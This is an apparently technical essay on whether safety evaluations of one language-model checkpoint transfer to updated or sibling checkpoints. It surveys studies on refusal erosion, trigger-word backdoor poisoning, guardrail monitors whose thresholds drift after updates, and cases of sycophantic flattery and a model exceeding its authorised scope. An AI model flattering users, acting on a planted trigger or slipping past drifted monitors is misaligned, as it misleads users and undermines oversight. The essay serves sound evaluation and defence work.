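Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that existing harmless datasets did comparatively modest damage, so they built harmless data intended to do more. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once on each of nine versions of this data and tested each model on 520 harmful prompts after 300 training steps. The share of responses without a refusal phrase was 69% for one model and between 5% and 32% for the other eight. This measure can overstate the harm, because an evasive or confused answer also lacks a refusal phrase.

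All nine runs started from the same model and trained on harmless answers for the same number of steps. A developer who tested the model at 5% and assumed the others were similar would have been badly wrong about the one at 69%.

Wang and colleagues tracked the same measure during training in a smaller model. In some runs it rose early and then fell part of the way back. Testing only the final checkpoint would have missed the worst part of those runs, which matters if the developer might release an earlier checkpoint because it does better on some other task.

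In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 300 checkpoints from four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model separately on harmless tasks, on refusals and on harmful answers, and tested the resulting models at five stages of training. For the test, they applied four automated jailbreak methods to harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that got a harmful response.

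They compared this rate with a score computed from the parameters alone. The score measures how closely a checkpoint's change from its base model resembles the change that training on harmful answers produces. For each base model, the rank correlation between the score and attack success across all its checkpoints was between 0.72 and 0.93, where 1 means both rank the checkpoints in the same order.

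Much of that agreement comes from comparing different kinds of training. The correlation within a single run was positive in 46 of 60 runs, with a median of 0.52. After controlling for the kind of training and its stage, the correlation was 0.52 for one base model, about 0.3 for two others and −0.18 for the fourth. Behaviour therefore seems to follow parameter drift to some extent, which gives mild support for reasoning from one checkpoint to the next. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the checkpoints, so it could be high whether attack success rose by one point or by fifty.

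In a separate experiment, Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word. When 500 of the 1,000 training examples were of this kind, the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger. At most 0.5% of responses to ordinary prompts were toxic, so a probe set without the trigger would have shown almost no toxicity.

Small changes in the share of triggered examples made a large difference. At 1% the attack mostly failed, by 2% it worked on two of the base models, and by 5% the other two showed a clear shift. Two sibling models whose training data differ by a few percent can therefore behave very differently on the same triggered prompt.

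### Models with matching scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. All 50 versions had almost the same accuracy on the standard test images, but their accuracy on some altered images, such as pixelated ones, varied many times as much. The researchers called the problem *underspecification*, because the training recipe and the standard test together don't determine which of many equally good models a developer gets.

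Similar gaps in safety behaviour appear in more recent experiments with language models, although these models differ in more than their seeds. Xiao and Aranguri repeated OLMo 2's preference training with parts of the data removed. Removing random pairs had little effect on how often the model responded harmfully to requests with formatting instructions. When they instead removed the 3,000 pairs that a language model rated most likely to teach toxic answers, less than 1% of the data, the harmful response rate fell by more than half and the maths score hardly changed.

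| Pairs removed, out of 378,341 | Harmful responses | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% |
| 3,000 at random | 6.8% | 73.5% |
| 12,000 at random | 8.2% | 71.0% |
| 30,000 at random | 6.7% | 72.0% |
| 3,000 judged most toxic | 3.5% | 71.9% |

The rows with random removals are some of the better evidence that sibling models can behave alike. They cover only one behaviour in one model, but the researchers retrained the model each time from the same starting checkpoint and tested it on the same 120 prompts.

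In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They included safety material, such as refusals and harmful passages rewritten with warnings, in one model's training text from the start, in another's after 20% of training and in a third's after 60%. The fourth model got no safety material and trained only on text that had passed a safety filter.

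The four models' average scores on seven capability tests were close, from 35.6% to 37.2%, but their attack success rates differed, and the safest model depended on the test conditions. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started getting safety material after 20% or 60% of training. After further training on maths problems, the safest were those that got it from the start or after 20%. With a decoding method that avoids text the model marks as potentially unsafe, the model that got safety material from the start was the safest both before and after the maths training.

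In these examples, a suitable safety test could reveal the differences. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that also matched on the safety test. They trained one copy of a Qwen1.5 model at each of three sizes on 1,000 safe responses. They trained a second copy on 1,000 harmful responses first, then gave it the same safety training. On 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, every group had an average attack success rate below 0.5%.

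They then trained both copies on the same harmful examples and tested them along the way. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Harmful examples in the later update | 0.5B, safety training only | 0.5B, harmful data first | 4B, safety training only | 4B, harmful data first | 7B, safety training only | 7B, harmful data first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
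| 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| 400 | 27.0% | 31.6% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| 800 | 22.9% | 30.1% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The clearest difference is at 4B, where the copy with earlier harmful training was 12 points worse after 200 examples, though the gap had closed by 800. At 7B the gap was only 3 to 6 points throughout, which could be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 8 points. A model's earlier training can therefore affect how quickly it loses its refusals, but the later update mattered far more in these experiments, since both copies went from almost no harmful responses to rates between 18% and 48% after 200 examples.

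Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference before the update by translating the models' internal states into words. At each position, they counted how many of the 20 top-ranked words named a harmful goal or a means to it. The copies with harmful training in their past had more of these words on average, but the largest difference for any model size was about 0.1 words out of 20. That is a small signal for an evaluator who has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

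### A monitor kept for the next version

Many developers supplement a model's own refusals with a *monitor*, a classifier that reads the model's activations or outputs and flags unsafe behaviour. A typical monitor scores each prompt and flags it if the score reaches a threshold, which the developer might set so that 1% of harmless prompts are flagged. When the developer replaces the model, the old monitor may still run, but it now reads activations from a model it wasn't trained on.

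In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained simple monitors on the activations of public models, set the thresholds to give a 1% false alarm rate, and applied the unchanged monitors to the next version or training stage. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates, with 2,000 to 6,000 harmless test prompts in each. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

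The next table shows some of these updates. *Detection* is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags. *AUROC* is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Update | False alarms, as a multiple of the old rate | Detection, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
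| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, instruct models | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, preference training | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, preference training | 0.78 | 83%, 78% | 0.987, 0.986 |

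(The multiples are averages of many ratios from random splits of the data, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the average rates.)

In the first row, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. With a million harmless prompts a day, that would be about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,100. The change in the fourth row is more dangerous because the monitor went from missing about a quarter of harmful prompts to missing nearly two-thirds.

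AUROC barely moved in either case because it depends only on how the scores rank prompts, not on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate is then 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 15%. The ranking, and therefore AUROC, stays the same. In the real updates, both the average and the spread of scores changed, and together these changes explained most of the drift.

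The same stored prompts can reveal or hide a large change in false alarms, depending on what the evaluator computes from them. Shire and Kim compared two checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. A check for a large drop in AUROC caught only 2% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved. Counting false alarms on stored harmless prompts before and after the update caught 94% of them and correctly cleared 89% of the other cases.

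The measured change also depends on the prompts. Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, false alarms rose by only 17% on the main test set but more than doubled on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that were worded to sound dangerous.

Even a little training can make a threshold produce far more false alarms than intended. After a fine-tuning run of only 25 steps on safety data, false alarms at the worst-affected layer of Mistral-7B were 21 times the target. A run of 100 steps on the same kind of data raised them to about 10 times the target, so the longer run did not cause more drift. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions caused much less drift.

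The two rows on preference training look stable, as does the next training stage of both models. The later updates as a group were steadier than the first group, which mostly compared base models with their instruct versions. But the two groups also differed in prompt format, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

A monitor's performance can also stay steady while the model's behaviour changes. For OLMo 2 7B, the monitor's false alarm and detection rates hardly changed during preference training, but the model began to comply with harmful requests that ended in a formatting instruction. The monitor classifies prompts as harmful or harmless, and a model can represent that difference as clearly as before while refusing less often.

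### Two updates at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in offline evaluations, the fixed tests run before release, and that users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it relied on the offline and trial results. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes might have made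 the model more sycophantic.

This change between two versions of one product was large enough for ordinary users to notice within days. The fixed tests missed it because none of them was designed to detect it, so more prompts of the same kinds would not have helped.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a successful use of testing, but showing a change between versions would also require results from the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release earlier that month.

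### Sudden changes and widely spaced checkpoints

Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on how far apart the tested checkpoints are. In the 4B Qwen models with only safety training, attack success rose from 0.2% to 32.9% over 200 harmful examples, or 50 parameter updates. Even at a constant rate, it would have passed 1% by the second update. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 50 updates would see a jump where saving every update might show a smooth climb. Released versions are even further apart, so the monitor results and the GPT-4o case can't show whether the change was gradual or abrupt.

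The reward hacking experiment is the strongest evidence of a sudden change, because the researchers tracked the scores through training and several rose together. The best evidence of a gradual change comes from OLMo 2's preference training, but it rests on ten prompts. The difference may not matter much for a safety claim. A slow rise gives an evaluator more chances to notice, but only if her prompts include the kind on which the model's behaviour is getting worse.

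Nearly all of these results are also averages over prompts. They don't show whether neighbouring checkpoints fail on the same prompts, so we can't tell how closely real training runs resemble the case of a moving failure region.

Published cases also over-represent failures, because a training run whose checkpoints all behave alike rarely becomes a paper or a news story. Xiao and Aranguri searched for behaviours that preference training had changed, and Wang and colleagues designed their data to weaken refusals, so it would be a mistake to treat the rates in such studies as typical of ordinary training.

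The nine updates in Shire and Kim's second group are the closest to a fair sample here, because they used a rule to fix the list before they had any scores. False alarms at least doubled in two of the nine and fell by more than half in one. If the nine were independent draws from all such updates, a 95% interval for the share with a change this large in either direction would run from about 7% to 70%. Several share a model, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

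## Applying a tested checkpoint's result to an untested one

Suppose an evaluator tests checkpoint 39 on 1,000 random prompts and sees no failures. The developer then trains the model a little longer and releases checkpoint 40. The evaluator's 0.3% bound on the failure rate applies only to checkpoint 39. Since behaviour can change sharply over a short stretch of training, she needs a separate argument for checkpoint 40. The table lists four kinds of argument, from strongest to weakest.

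| Argument | What it requires | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Certified region | The parameters of both models, and a proof about every model in a region around the tested one | One bound for every model in the region, including models nobody has trained yet |
| Output distance | Both models' probabilities for a sample of responses | A limit on how far the two failure rates differ, under any definition of "unsafe" |
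| Retest | Access to the released model, prompts and a judge | A new bound for that model under that judge |
| Similarity | Benchmark scores and knowledge of how each model was made | A judgement, usually without a number |

A full retest can give a bound as tight as the original. It ranks third because it covers only one model and one definition of "unsafe", and someone has to repeat it for every release.

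### A region in which every model passes

*Provably Safe Model Updates* describes how to find a *locally invariant domain*. This is a connected region of parameter space that contains the current model, and in which every model meets a stated requirement on average over a stated distribution of inputs. A region containing only the current model always qualifies, but it leaves no room for updates, so the method looks for a large one. For a classifier, it works like this:

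1. Choose the requirement, such as an accuracy of at least 90% on inputs from D.
2. Give each parameter an interval around its current value. Together the intervals form a box in parameter space.
3. For each test example, compute a range for every value inside the network. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the next weight lies between −0.6 and −0.4, the result lies between −1.32 and −0.72. This *interval bound propagation* costs at most four times as much as running the network once.
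4. Compare the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. If the correct label still wins, every model in the box classifies that example correctly.
5. Enlarge the box for as long as enough examples pass this worst-case check.
6. Train on new data, and move any parameter that leaves its interval back to the nearest end. If the interval is 0.9 to 1.1 and training proposes 1.3, the parameter becomes 1.1.

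The last step works with any training algorithm and any data, even data an attacker chose. A reviewer can also check whether a released checkpoint is in the box without running it, by comparing its parameters with the intervals.

The worst-case check gives a single pass or fail for each example, so the evaluator is estimating one average and doesn't need a union bound, even though the box contains infinitely many models. If she could run such a check on a language model and all 1,000 random prompts passed, the one-model formula would apply to the whole box. With 95% confidence, every model in it would have a failure rate of at most 0.3%.

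*Provably Safe Model Updates* uses more general corrections for the finite sample. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed worst-case error rate, and Chebyshev's inequality adds up to 7.1.

Either correction requires examples that were not used to choose the box. Otherwise the optimiser can fit the box to those examples, which is another form of adaptive reuse. The paper calls for an evaluation set held out from training, but its published algorithm lists the same data for training the model and finding the box. An evaluator should require a fresh sample for the final certificate.

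### What researchers have certified so far

The experiments certified small networks, or small layers on top of large ones. In one experiment, a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learned to recognise handwritten digits, two new digits at a time. By a rough count, it has fewer than 100,000 parameters. It did about as well as networks trained with standard methods to avoid forgetting earlier tasks, and those methods offer no guarantee.

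In the language experiments, the large models stayed frozen and only turned each text into a list of numbers. The researchers trained a linear layer on these lists to recognise hate speech in one dataset, certified a box for that layer, and then updated it on five other datasets. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original dataset, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new one. A linear layer from 3,072 numbers to two labels has only 6,146 parameters, so certifying its updates is a much smaller problem than certifying an update to the language model itself.

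The guarantee can also limit how much a model learns from later training. In the hardest version of the digit test, an ordinary box limited accuracy on the second task to 20%. When the researchers used some of the second task's data in advance to choose which 82.5% of the network's parameters to freeze, accuracy averaged about 73% but varied widely between runs. Finding the box and training on two tasks took 43 seconds, while ordinary training took 16.

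Depth and width are the main obstacles to certifying larger models. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 terms, each of size 1 with a random sign. The total is typically about 64 in size. If every weight can move by 1%, the total can move by 41. A single unit can reach that worst case, but the method then treats these ranges as independent. It can use an earlier value's maximum to bound one unit in the next layer and the same value's minimum to bound another, although no single model could have both. The ranges grow with each layer, so in a deep network the method may allow almost no change to the early layers.

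Even a perfect certificate would cover only the chosen requirement and distribution. A box certified for accuracy on one hate-speech dataset gives no guarantee about jailbreaks or another dataset. The bound holds uniformly over the models in the box, but it covers only each model's average performance over inputs, so all of them could fail on the same rare prompt. A developer who wants several guarantees can find a box for each and keep the model in their overlap, which shrinks with each added requirement.

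### How far apart the responses are

If nobody can certify a region, the evaluator can compare the two models' responses. The *total variation distance* between two models at a prompt is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses. It is 0 if both models give each response the same probability and 1 if they have no possible response in common.

The responses that a judge labels harmful are one such set. At any prompt x, the unsafe probabilities of checkpoints t and s therefore differ by at most their distance at x, written d(x). Averaging over D gives

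|R(t) − R(s)| ≤ average of d(x)

Token probabilities offer another way to bound this distance. Draw a response from the tested model, divide its probability under that model by its probability under the untested one, and take the natural logarithm. The average over responses and prompts is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* per response, measured in units called nats. Call it K. Pinsker's inequality states that the distance at each prompt is at most the square root of half the divergence there. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so

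|R(t) − R(s)| ≤ √(K/2)

With K = 0.02 nats, the failure rates could differ by 10 percentage points. To guarantee that they differ by at most one point, K must be 0.0002, which is an average of 0.0000004 nats per token for a 500-token response.

The square-root bound is nearly exact for failure rates around 50%, since a change from 45% to 55% requires a divergence of at least 0.0201 nats. It is far too pessimistic for rare failures. If R is the tested model's failure rate and R′ the untested model's, a sharper inequality is

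R ln(R/R′) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − R′)) ≤ K

This holds because sorting responses into harmful and harmless cannot increase the divergence between two models. The last column of the table uses the sharper inequality for a tested model with a failure rate of at most 0.3%.

| Average KL divergence per response | Largest change, by the square-root bound | Highest failure rate for the untested model |
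|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10 points | 2.9% |
| 0.002 nats | 3.2 points | 0.79% |
| 0.0002 nats | 1 point | 0.42% |
| 0.00002 nats | 0.3 points | 0.34% |

The evaluator doesn't know K exactly, and a sample may give a poor estimate of it. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a few rare responses can account for most of the divergence, and the sample may miss them all. Estimating the distance directly is safer. For each response drawn from the tested model, she computes 1 minus the ratio of the untested model's probability to the tested model's, and replaces any negative result with 0. These values lie between 0 and 1, and their average estimates the average distance. With 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 15,000 prompts.

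At temperature 0, she can count the prompts on which the two checkpoints respond differently. If they differ on 10 of 1,000 random prompts, their failure rates differ by at most 1.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

The limit holds for every judge, including ones that don't exist yet. She can compute it without a judge, and she only needs the released model to score existing responses, not to write new ones. But she can conclude very little about safety from a large distance. Two models that word their refusals differently can be almost as far apart as possible and still refuse exactly the same requests. I expect the limit to be too loose to use for most real updates, except very light fine-tuning or a change such as storing the parameters at lower precision.

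Distances also add up. If each of ten successive updates has an average distance of at most one point, the last model's failure rate can differ from the first's by ten points. The evaluator should therefore measure each release against the checkpoint she tested, not against the previous release.

### Testing the released model

If the evaluator can run checkpoint 40, the obvious step is to test it on the same prompts as checkpoint 39, which makes small changes easier to see. Suppose checkpoint 39 fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and checkpoint 40 fails on 30, with 18 failures in common. The shared failures cancel out, leaving 12 prompts on which only checkpoint 40 fails and two on which only checkpoint 39 fails.

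If the two checkpoints were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these 14 prompts, and the new checkpoint would fail on 12 or more of them only 0.6% of the time. If she had used a separate set of 1,000 prompts for each checkpoint, a rise from 20 failures to 30 would have been much less convincing, because a rise at least that large happens by chance about 8% of the time.

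Random sampling of responses adds noise. If a checkpoint fails half the time on each of 40 prompts, running it twice will give different verdicts on about 20 of them. Running the old checkpoint twice shows how much disagreement to expect without any update, and collecting several responses per prompt reduces this noise.

The old prompts can reveal that a model has got worse, but if the developer has used the earlier results, the evaluator needs fresh prompts to support a new bound. Giving the fresh prompts to both checkpoints takes twice as many responses as testing only the new one, but it gives her both a valid bound for the new model and a paired comparison of the two checkpoints.

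A small recheck reliably detects only large changes. If checkpoint 40 gives no unsafe responses to 100 fresh prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3%. If its failure rate had risen from 0.3% to 1%, the recheck would still find no unsafe responses 37% of the time.

### When to repeat the whole assessment

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out when developers should reassess their most advanced models. Following the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It appeared on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

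That chapter concerns *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Developers must always consider four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and another whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

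- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools change materially, for instance through further training after pretraining or more computation per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

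If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change. It can keep any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it defines in advance by time, training computation or stage of development. It must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold.

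This list is sensible, but the first trigger is partly circular because a developer often can't tell whether a model's tendencies have changed materially without testing them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked fine in OpenAI's fixed tests. Developers can avoid the circularity by adding triggers that need no behavioural test, such as any change to the parameters, the system prompt or the available tools. They could then use a small paired test to decide whether a full repeat is necessary.

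### Which checkpoint the developer tested

Readers can apply these arguments only if they know which checkpoint the published results describe. xAI ran all the evaluations in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint", and the card doesn't describe how that checkpoint differs from the released model. xAI reports that the tested checkpoint answered harmful requests at a rate of 0.00, which could be anything below 0.5% before rounding. Outsiders can't apply even that figure to the released model. Publishing the average distance between the two checkpoints' responses would help.

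The practice in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is better because the results describe the final deployed checkpoint unless xAI states otherwise. However, outside testers got an early snapshot for their work on refusals and deceptive behaviour, so their checks and the published scores concern different checkpoints. The card also doesn't report what those testers found.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the final checkpoint unless it says otherwise. Anthropic's tests of earlier checkpoints can show whether a risk was rising or falling during training, but the final checkpoint still needs its own test.

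A checkpoint's test result may not cover every setting in which the checkpoint can run. Grok 4.20, for example, can run as a single agent or as several. xAI reports that it carried out 30% of malicious agent tasks in single-agent mode, but gives no rate for multi-agent mode. Multi-agent mode uses the same parameters, but for this purpose it is an untested member of the model family.

### The European test for similar models

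Under the EU Code, developers can also skip some checks on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. They make the comparison separately for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the reference model:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication. Otherwise, it must have completed a full assessment that found its systemic risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report.
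- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the model's risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk in question.
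2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

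The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. The wording of the second and third conditions varies between copies. The web edition in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. Its third condition leaves out architecture and access to tools. A developer relying on the exemption should check the Commission's own PDF.

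A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluations for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to it after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. The developer still has to carry out its own full assessment before release.

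None of the conditions requires a certified region or a limit on output distance. The second is a form of retesting, but it measures what a model can do rather than how often it behaves unsafely. For some risks, lower capability is a good argument for safety. If a model knows less about making weapons than its predecessor, a jailbreak can extract less, even if the new model refuses less often. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, where a slightly less capable model could still be more deceptive. Only the third condition covers that possibility, but it is limited to known differences, and a developer who hasn't looked for a change in behaviour may not know of one.

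The "negligible margin of error" also requires a lot of data. On a 1,000-question benchmark with scores near 50%, the difference between two models tested on separate questions has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 19,000 questions for each model. A paired comparison needs fewer if the models agree on most questions. Without enough questions, a developer could mistake a failure to detect a difference for evidence that there isn't one.

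xAI's published scores show how hard the second condition can be to apply, although neither card claims the exemption. Grok 4's scores come from the later card, so the test conditions may have differed.

| Benchmark | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons knowledge (WMDP) | 87% | 85.2% |
| Chemical weapons knowledge (WMDP) | 83% | 77.5% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP) | 79% | 81.4% |
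| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | 43% | 30% |

Grok 4 Fast scores lower on the biological and chemical tests. On the two cyber tests, it scores 2.4 points higher on knowledge but 13 points lower on CyBench, which has only 40 challenges, so the CyBench difference could be chance. Whether the model qualifies for cyber risk would depend on whether the 2.4-point gain counts as minor.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging". The speaker gave the example of a developer that trains three sizes of Claude at once, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the others. The smaller models would probably be less capable, which helps meet the second condition. But similar safeguards don't guarantee similar refusal rates, which can vary widely between fine-tuning runs that differ only in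 their harmless training data.

The exemption also allows chains of comparisons. A similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one once it has completed its own assessment and the AI Office has its report. Small increases in risk can add up along the chain, just as output distances do. The first model in the chain may never have had a full assessment under the Code, because being on the market before July 2025 is enough to meet the first condition. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the checks it skipped.
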